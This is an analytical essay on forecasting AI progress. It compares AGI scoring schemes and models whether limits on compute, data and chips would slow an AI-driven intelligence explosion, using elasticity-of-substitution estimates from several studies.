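Five abilities account for 27 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained: reasoning, mathematics, hearing, vision, and reading and writing. Its score for memory storage stayed at zero. The storage tests include recalling the name of someone the model met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that colleagues discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model without it has to relearn the context of its work in every session.

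A perfect score would still fall short of transformative AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition excludes six physical or sensory abilities that the human theory includes. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A system could score 100% and still cost too much to employ, and cost was the biggest obstacle in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast.

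Two careful graders could also reach different scores, because the definition describes tasks and gives examples but sets no fixed exam. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition's precise standard of comparison, the well-educated adult, but objects that it doesn't state whether prompted performance is enough. This matters for office work, where an employee who can answer any question but never starts a task without instructions is of limited use.

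### What an average hides

A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at 0% would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if the missing ability were memory storage, the system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averages that penalise uneven profiles. They belong to a family called generalised means:

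generalised mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The *s* values are the ten scores, and *p* determines how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. At *p* = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean of the scores, which is the tenth root of their product. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

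To show the effect of a bottleneck, Fourati imagines a model with the same scores as GPT-5, except that it scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage. The ordinary average rises by only three points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%.

However, most of that jump comes from an arbitrary choice. A single zero should make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If he used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would already be about 39%, although a model with 1% of human memory would be almost as forgetful as one with none. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. Similar percentages on such different scales are weak support for the measure.

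These formulas treat all ten abilities alike, so they can't show which weakness matters most for a given job. A system without long-term memory might still prove a theorem in an afternoon. Whether it could manage a six-month project depends on whether rereading its notes is a good enough substitute for memory, which is the question behind the disputed arrow in the six-milestone map. A forecaster therefore needs the arrows as well as a profile of the system's gaps to find the bottleneck.

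### One breakthrough and a lot of ordinary research

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use the profile to forecast when AI will meet the definition, which Khoja helped write. They sort the gaps by the size of the advance needed to close them: ordinary research and engineering, a standard breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift like the pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. They think ordinary work can probably close every gap except memory storage, which needs a standard breakthrough.

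Their case is strongest where scores are already rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of its place in a scene, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. The problem of invented facts also looks solvable. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test, but Anthropic's Claude models gave them much less often, so at least one company had already found a way to reduce them.

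They also argue that several gaps share a cause. Leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when somebody describes the puzzles in words, which suggests that their reasoning is adequate but their vision is poor. Better vision would therefore raise the scores for reasoning and working memory too, so it would have many outgoing arrows on a dependency map.

The argument is weaker for understanding the physical world. IntPhys 2 tests whether models can judge if the events in a video are physically possible, and in 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott wouldn't be surprised if ordinary engineering fixed this, since general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, but they had no rising trend to support that view. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that it may take more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott's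 evidence on memory is mostly that the heads of leading AI companies discuss the problem and have ideas for solving it. This suggests that companies are working on the problem, but not how hard it is to solve.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a repost of his essay with Hiscott, he said the latest models had made him more confident in those figures.

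The 95% threshold partly solves the averaging problem. A model with no memory storage can't score more than 90%, so the forecast requires a model to earn over half the available points for storage. But a high threshold also requires models to do well on almost every ability. Khoja and Hiscott discuss seven in which the models fall short. If progress on each were independent, an overall chance of 50% would require an average chance of about 91% for each. Their argument about vision makes this requirement less demanding, because gaps with a common cause are likely to close together.

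The size of the breakthrough that memory needs is the hardest part of the forecast to check, because researchers may not be able to tell a standard breakthrough from a paradigm shift until they have made it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview shortly before the essay appeared that AGI was about a decade away, although he may have been using a more demanding definition of AGI.

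The published scores are too old to test the forecast. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used scores from their original table. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score of 57% almost certainly understates what the leading systems of late 2026 can do. The SPACE results do imply a checkable prediction, since a straight line through the two scores reaches the human average in about June 2026, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

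### The 2021 milestones in 2026

AI systems have since gained several abilities that Cremer and Whittlestone's experts thought were missing, including grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics. According to the forum post *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems then scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after every model had failed to solve the hardest problem.

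AI systems have only partly achieved flexible memory. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes memory features as already widely used, but methods that change a model's weights after release as still a research topic. Assistants can therefore look up what a user told them last month, but that is different from getting better at a job through practice.

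AI has become better at inferring some kinds of unobservable things than others. GPT-5 got full marks for working out what people believe, but that year's best models could barely tell possible from impossible events in a video. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works. Robots still struggle to work in unstructured settings, another of the experts' milestones, although self-driving vehicles are now deployed on a mass scale.

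Cremer and Whittlestone's map defined variable binding but included no test for it, which exposes a problem with the method. They expected variable binding to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. Models can now do both, but we can't tell from the map whether they acquired variable binding along the way or managed without it. Variable binding also couldn't have worked as an early warning, because nobody could have used the map to check for it before the milestones it was supposed to predict.

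Flexible memory was a better choice. Four years later, Hendrycks and colleagues started from human psychology and singled out nearly the same gap. The abilities that Cremer and Whittlestone expected flexible memory to lead to, such as continual learning, are also still incomplete.

### How the question shapes the list

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) also interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, but produced a very different list. In August and September 2025, they asked researchers how AI might automate AI research, whether the path to this was clear and what might constrain it. Computing came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5.

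Cremer and Whittlestone's 32 milestones don't include a shortage of chips. The closest is "scalability", the ability to learn more without needing disproportionately more data and computing power. That presents the same shortage as a fault in the method. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, since people are more likely to mention a chip shortage when asked what might hold back a research programme than when asked what deep learning will never be able to do. It can't explain all of it, because the two groups were also different people, interviewed years apart.

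In the later interviews, fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. On a dependency map, that would put research judgement before fully automated research, possibly as the only route to it.

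The choice of experts also affected the answers. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. One company researcher said colleagues had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, so a forecaster who interviews only their staff will probably get a short list of obstacles.

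The counts are easy to overinterpret. Some participants who mentioned computing saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more. Participants who didn't mention data may simply not have thought of it, since nobody gave them a list to rate. Field identified the themes without a second researcher to check them, and only 25 of the 182 people the team invited took part.

A forecaster can guard against some of this by asking every expert both what AI systems still can't do and what would slow progress even if they could do it. Experts can also help write the indicator questions that would show whether a gap is closing. It would also help to ask which problems on an expert's list would become easy, or stop mattering, if developers solved one of the others. The forecaster could then use the answers to draw the arrows between problems, which Cremer and Whittlestone had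 to work out for themselves.

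## Whether a scarce input stops progress or slows it

The four designs make different assumptions about shortages. A forecaster who looks for the lowest ceiling assumes that the scarcest input sets the size of a training run, however plentiful the others are. A forecaster who imagines removing a constraint may find that another input was already making up for the shortage. Each assumption fits some cases. Chips can't train anything without electricity, but researchers who are short of chips can respond by choosing their experiments more carefully.

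Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. It matters most for AI research. If AI systems could supply almost unlimited research labour while chips remained scarce, the elasticity between the two would largely determine how much faster AI improved.

### From a strict minimum to a gradual slowdown

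Suppose progress depends on computing, K, and research labour, L, which either people or AI systems can supply. Both are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1, and so does the pace of progress, Y. If neither input can replace the other at all, then:

Y = min(K, L)

A hundred times more labour would leave the pace at 1, because computing hasn't grown. The constant-elasticity formula allows for partial replacement:

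Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the kind of average that Fourati used for scoring uneven abilities, with an added weight, α, for computing. The value of ρ determines how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, so if one stays fixed, more of the other can raise the pace only up to a limit.

With equal weights (α = 0.5), ρ = −0.2 and a hundredfold increase in labour, the calculation is:

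- 100^−0.2 ≈ 0.4
- Y ≈ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4)^−5 = 0.7^−5 ≈ 6

As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and leaves 0.5^−5, or 32. The answer depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
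| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | No limit |

The formula also identifies the bottleneck. When computing grows by 1%, the pace grows by this fraction of 1%:

αK^ρ ÷ [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

At the start, 1% more of either input adds 0.5%. Once labour has grown a hundredfold, with ρ = −0.2, 1% more computing adds about 0.7% and 1% more labour adds about 0.3%. Computing is now the bottleneck, but extra researchers still help. After a 100,000-fold increase in labour, the figures are about 0.9% for computing and 0.1% for labour. Progress never stops, but adding labour becomes a steadily less effective way to speed it up.

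Analysts can estimate these percentages from company budgets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a company that minimizes its costs will divide its spending between inputs in proportion to these percentages. If computing takes two-thirds of the research budget, 1% more computing should increase research output by about 0.67%.

### How much unlimited researchers could do

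A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. Tom Davidson thinks this could happen. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he examines what he considers the best objection, which is that researchers have to run experiments and experiments take chips, so past some point additional AI researchers would mostly be waiting for results.

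Epoch AI quantified this objection using an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. Davidson calculates that, with this value, unlimited researchers would speed up progress about sixfold at most. He reports that estimates from across the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit the speedup to between about 2 and about 100 times.

Davidson's definition of an explosion requires effective training compute to grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. If better algorithms normally triple effective compute each year, that is more than ten years of progress in one. This is impossible if progress can speed up at most sixfold. It is possible if the limit is 32-fold, but under the formula, averaging ten times the normal pace would take about a thousand times today's labour, even if new ideas don't get harder to find.

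Davidson gives good reasons not to rely on the manufacturing figure. It comes from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. It also describes the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. That would exceed the limit of 5.7 without adding staff, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

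Companies can also reorganise. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms at first can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers, but later invent methods that suit the new balance. This would explain why long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could find such methods in days or weeks. They might rely on small experiments, design better experiments, or stop unpromising ones early, and only one of these approaches has to work. But some discoveries depend on the results of earlier experiments, which take time to finish however many researchers there are.

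Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and gives an explosion a 10% to 40% chance. He says the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But it seems to matter sooner under his own formula. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is 32 times today's if ρ is 0, but only 10 times if ρ is −0.2.

Davidson's limits also depend on giving computing and labour equal weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing takes 59% to 75% of research spending, with a central figure of 67%. With computing weighted at 67% and ρ = −0.2, the limit falls from 32 to about 7.6. Davidson considers any limit below ten implausible, based on his conversations with researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, but he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

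The sceptics' version is also hard to reconcile with history. By Greenblatt and Lifland's figures, the computing available for AI research has grown by seven orders of magnitude since 2012. If research labour grew a thousandfold over the same period, computing per researcher rose 10,000-fold. If the two inputs are also balanced today and ρ is −0.4, then computing was so scarce in 2012 that 1% more labour would have sped up progress by only about 0.02%. It's hard to believe that adding researchers helped so little. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing, since those experiments have become far more expensive.

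### What AI companies' choices show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both ways of counting. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices:

ln(computing ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.6 if companies use 2.6% more computing per employee when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, so a fixed supply of one puts no limit on progress.

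Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw computing, and at −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments by dividing research computing by training computing. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the scarcest input alone determines output.

The same spending history can support either answer, depending on whether we measure the price of a unit of computing or of a near-frontier experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if computing could replace labour. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive relative to labour probably can't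 do without it.

The data can't settle which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's ratio of research to training computing, one to three in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing into experiments and 10% into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. An error in the ratio does no harm if it is the same every year, but a ratio this uncertain gives little reason to assume that the error is constant.

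The estimate for raw computing is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently as a check, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would make the inputs complements. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could easily be 1. Even if σ were exactly 0.89, giving the inputs equal weights would put the limit at more than 300 times today's pace, which would hardly constrain progress for a long time.

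### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates differ because researchers don't know how much they can learn from small models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies this as a central disagreement about the software intelligence explosion.

Davidson argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a method halves the computing needed for a given level of ability, they can run twice as many experiments at that level. The method doesn't change how many near-frontier experiments they can run, because it improves the largest models equally. But Davidson thinks the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, since training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

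The best answer to this is that some of the progress came from the larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that algorithms improved efficiency 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In logarithmic terms, progress was less than half as fast at small scale.

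An extreme version of this idea brings back the strict minimum:

AI ability = min(algorithms, training compute) × training compute

If training compute stops growing, better algorithms help only until they reach the level that the available compute can exploit. After that, no new algorithm would help until somebody built more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation. Developers expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that worked well at large scale. If they faced a lasting shortage, they might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical data can't rule this out, because the leading developers have never faced such a shortage.

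### A limit on speed is different from a loss of acceleration

A company's research could stop accelerating even if its pace has no upper limit. Each new AI system might add researchers, but progress will slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

Ho and Whitfill measure this with the returns to research, r. Doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, and when AI systems do the research, progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. They estimated r from OpenAI's annual growth since late 2022, using continuous rates. Computing grew at 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1, which means that efficiency tripled each year. With computing weighted at two-thirds:

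r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This assumes that both inputs grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, so only its one-third weight counts, and r falls to about 0.32. The calculation uses ρ = 0, at which there is no limit on the speed of progress. Computing can therefore be a serious bottleneck even when labour can keep partly replacing it indefinitely.

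Davidson had concluded that returns were comfortably high enough at ρ = 0, so the weight given to computing is an important part of the disagreement. But 0.32 is uncertain too. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. The calculation also doesn't account for AI researchers becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous.

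Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other end by asking how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. They multiply three effects, and progress can keep accelerating by itself only if the product is above 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, and put the return to research at about 1 and the effect of algorithms on ability at about 6.5. The remaining effect therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

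The observed figure is lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If the productivity gain is spread evenly over those points, each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives roughly 0.6, which is below 1, so each round of improvement produces a smaller one.

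Even 9% may be too high. The engineers were rating their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think they probably exaggerated. Faster engineers also don't speed up the chips, so if labour makes up a third of research input and ρ is 0, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 3% a point. But 9% is an average, which can hide a rising trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, labour would have gained 19% a point over those eight, enough to pass the threshold.

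### Human, computing and data bottlenecks

These estimates describe the effects at a single point in time. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effects to weaken if a necessary input doesn't keep up, and they consider three kinds of input.

The first is human labour. AI systems may be able to write and run experiments but lack the judgement to choose good ones. In a study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

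Companies can run short of computing for experiments, for training finished models or for running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that AI labour has become much more valuable to the company, but also means that AI researchers increasingly compete for chips with the experiments they design.

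Uneven improvement can cause a temporary burst of progress. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need almost no computing, training would still use half as much as before. Efficiency would double and then stop improving. This is the formula with ρ = −1. A forecaster who saw only the early gains could mistake them for the start of an explosion.

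More capable AI can also ease the shortage of chips, since a company that earns more from its AI can buy more chips. An acceleration that depends on new chips would still be slower than one driven by software alone.

Data is the third kind of bottleneck. One essay that Cunningham and colleagues cite argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages and better training examples. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates past algorithmic progress is assuming that developers will keep finding better data at the same rate.

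### Why a data shortage might slow an acceleration without ending it

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that better data will become harder to get but that progress can still accelerate. A shortage in the amount of data is the least worrying kind, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less data and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

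The quality of training data is a harder problem. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create better examples itself. It can do this by thinking for longer or by attempting problems with checkable answers, but both take more computing power than copying an expert.

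New techniques have little training data about them. Current models work well with the transformer partly because they were trained on millions of posts and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, almost no such material will exist. Forethought calls the burden of making up for this shortage a "paradigm tax".

Its main argument is that these difficulties apply about equally at every stage. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If shortages make each stage take 50% longer, the stages last six months and one and a half months. The second stage still takes a quarter as long as the first.

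The conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. If the first stage took 50% longer but the second took six times as long, both would last six months and the acceleration would be gone. A commenter on Forethought's article suggested this might happen because good research judgement has to keep up as the field advances, which requires learning from few examples, and current AI is bad at that. For data quality, though, the handicap may be small. According to the article, developers in many areas already use data close to the limits of human expertise, and progress there plausibly hasn't slowed.

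Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes optimists who expect a quick solution because people learn from far less data than AI models do. Human learning shows that this is possible, but we can't infer from it when AI models will be able to do the same.

Forethought expects data shortages to cause the longest delays before and after the explosion. Developers have plenty of computer code to train on but few records of good research judgement, and that shortage could significantly delay automating AI research. After the explosion, AI would still have to learn thousands of other jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in one job. It is less sure that employers would share the recordings, because their staff's knowledge may be their advantage over competitors. Forethought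 would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time the explosion itself takes.

### The hardest tasks in the wider economy

Essential tasks that AI can't do may limit the whole economy in the same way. In The Gradient, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't help with construction, they suggest that the economy might only double in size. The constant-elasticity formula gives almost exactly this result with equal weights and ρ = −1. Essays become so cheap that their share of spending falls from 50% to about 1%.

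Ramani and Wang draw on the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argued that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". The same applies to research. If a biology study requires summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes, automating the summaries still leaves the laboratory work. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found historical evidence that supports this point: uneven innovation across American industries had slowed overall productivity growth. For example, better engine software can't transform cars if batteries don't improve too.

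Ramani and Wang say that the best case against their view is probably an exchange between Davidson and the economist Ben Jones. A strong reply is also possible within the formula itself, because the limit depends on how much of the economy AI can't improve. With ρ = −1:

limit = 1 ÷ (share of the economy that doesn't improve)

Output can at most double if half the economy doesn't improve, but it can grow twentyfold if only 5% doesn't. Ramani and Wang point to housing, energy, transport and health care, where regulation and complex physical work slow change. These sectors make up over a third of the American economy. If a third of the economy never improved and everything else became almost free, output could triple, which over 20 years would be growth of about 5.6% a year. Trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. A bottleneck can therefore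 rule out endless acceleration and still allow exceptionally fast growth for decades.

The share may also shrink. Once nearly all spending goes on buildings, anyone who can automate even part of construction could make a lot of money. Forethought expects competition to spread AI quickly after a software intelligence explosion, because companies that refused to use it would lose to those that did. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year.

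But many of the hardest sectors aren't very competitive. Ramani and Wang note that the publicly run London Underground pays its drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace some or all of them has existed for decades. Customers may also want certain things because a person provides them. Ramani and Wang think automated AI research would face many of the same obstacles, so we can't assume it would remove them for other sectors.

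### When programmers speed up

Software development is a good place to look for these effects, because AI has sped up coding much more than other steps. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A single pair of figures can't show whether a step stops progress or only slows it. Suppose, as an illustration, that the 180% increase in coding and the 30% increase in releases describe the same programmers. If coding has half the weight in producing a release, the formula fits these figures with ρ of about −2.3. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 35%, so releases would already be close to a hard limit. But if coding has a quarter of the weight and ρ is 0, a 2.8-fold increase in coding also gives 2.8^0.25, or about 1.3, times as many releases, and releases would keep rising with coding, without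 limit.

Other studies suggest that the slow step is code review, in which colleagues check proposed changes before adding them to a product. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the software company Faros AI collected from over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more sets of changes. But the average set was 154% larger, review took 91% longer, and bugs rose by 9%.

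These teams may have differed from the others in more than their use of AI, so the figures don't isolate its effect. They show that review hadn't stopped the flow of code. Reviewers approved almost twice as many sets of changes, each about two and a half times as large, or roughly five times as much code. Slower review can't fully explain why completed tasks rose only 21%, because the extra code was approved. Some of that code may have been longer than necessary.

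*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a long-term study by He and colleagues of one company's "2x mandate", also describes reviewing as the step that can't keep up. Companies can respond by having AI check code as well, or by giving it stricter specifications so that it writes less code and makes fewer mistakes. These changes are a small example of the reorganisation that Davidson expects in AI research. If they work, estimates of the elasticity from the first years of AI coding will turn out to be too low.

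## How earlier predictions of bottlenecks turned out

Estimates of how far one input can replace another are useful only if the list of inputs includes the ones that matter. Forecasters have been naming AI's next bottleneck since at least 2022, and their record gives some idea of how far to trust such lists. Some predictions failed because forecasters left out the constraint that mattered. Others failed because forecasters listed the right constraints but got an estimate badly wrong or assumed that developers would keep using the same methods.

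### The text that was due to run out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the supply of text. It forecast that developers would use up high-quality text, a mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, most likely in 2024. It also forecast that lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

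Datasets grew about as fast as they expected. They had estimated the high-quality stock at roughly 10 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues later noted that Meta had trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But developers didn't run out, because far more of the web turned out to be useful. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens and moved the most likely date for running out to 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which increased the stock about fivefold. They had also found that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss, which increased it another two- to fivefold.

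A thirtyfold correction postponed the date by only about four years, because datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year:

ln(30) ÷ ln(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years

The date also depends on how much text developers use per parameter. They can make a model cost less to run by making it smaller and training it on more text. If they used five times the standard amount of text per parameter, they would reach the limit in 2027. At a hundred times, they would have reached it in 2025.

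The 2022 forecast also assumed no major advance in using data efficiently. That assumption failed in late 2024, when developers learned to train reasoning models. Until then, according to Epoch AI, most developers had used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training. The new techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenth of the computing requires about a third of the text (1 ÷ √10), so this change alone would postpone the shortage by about 16 months. Post-training also produces its own data.

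Synthetic data has been less successful as a general replacement for human writing. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) covers more than a thousand small models trained on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The best mixtures of original and rephrased web pages contained about 30% rephrased text, and models trained only on rephrased text did worse than those trained only on the originals. In another study, the benefit of synthetic mathematics levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

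Repeating data has limits too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that repeating a small dataset first reduced a model's errors and then increased them, because the model began to fit its training text too closely. All these models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact limits may not carry over, but the results give little support to the idea that developers can manufacture unlimited text.

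Elon Musk has nevertheless claimed that AI has exhausted all human data for training, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* replies that this is the wrong way to think about how models use data. OpenMined has an interest in the question because it develops tools for using private data, but public text is indeed only part of all data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps hold about two quadrillion further tokens. They doubted that developers could use much of this, for legal and privacy reasons, and calculated that even all of it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half.

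The 2022 list correctly included data, but the estimate of usable text and the assumed method were wrong. Villalobos et al. had also given only a 20% chance, based on a poll of colleagues, that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040. This chance is separate from the date when developers will have used all the text, and people who quoted only the date made the forecast sound much gloomier than it was.

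### From packaging to power to chips

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how the tightest constraint on new AI computing has moved since 2023. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, gives much the same history and extends it to the end of the decade:

| Period | Tightest constraint | What made it slow to expand |
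|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Advanced packaging | The industry had to build most of the capacity from scratch |
| 2024–2025 | Power for data centres | Grid connections and new plants take years |
| 2026 | Logic wafers and memory | New factories take two to four years |
| 2028–2030 (forecast) | Lithography machines | One company makes them, about 70 a year |

Logic wafers are the silicon discs from which chip makers cut processors, and lithography machines use light to print the circuits on them. CNAS and Patel both have some reason to stress scarcity. CNAS uses it to argue for tighter controls on exports to China, and Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. But companies on both sides of the market describe the same change. The head of TSMC said in January 2026 that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers, not power, and an OpenAI executive said in March that it was memory.

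Epoch AI's 2024 ceilings covered packaging, memory, wafers and power, so its list of bottlenecks holds up well, but its ranking of the stages of chip production did not last. Packaging, which it had considered one of the scarcest stages, expanded quickly. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. That growth of about 2.2-fold a year is slightly above the range Epoch AI had projected for chip output.

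Wafers, by contrast, seemed plentiful in 2024 but later became scarce. Even in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. If their wafer use had tripled every year while supply stayed constant, they would have taken nearly two years to use the entire supply.

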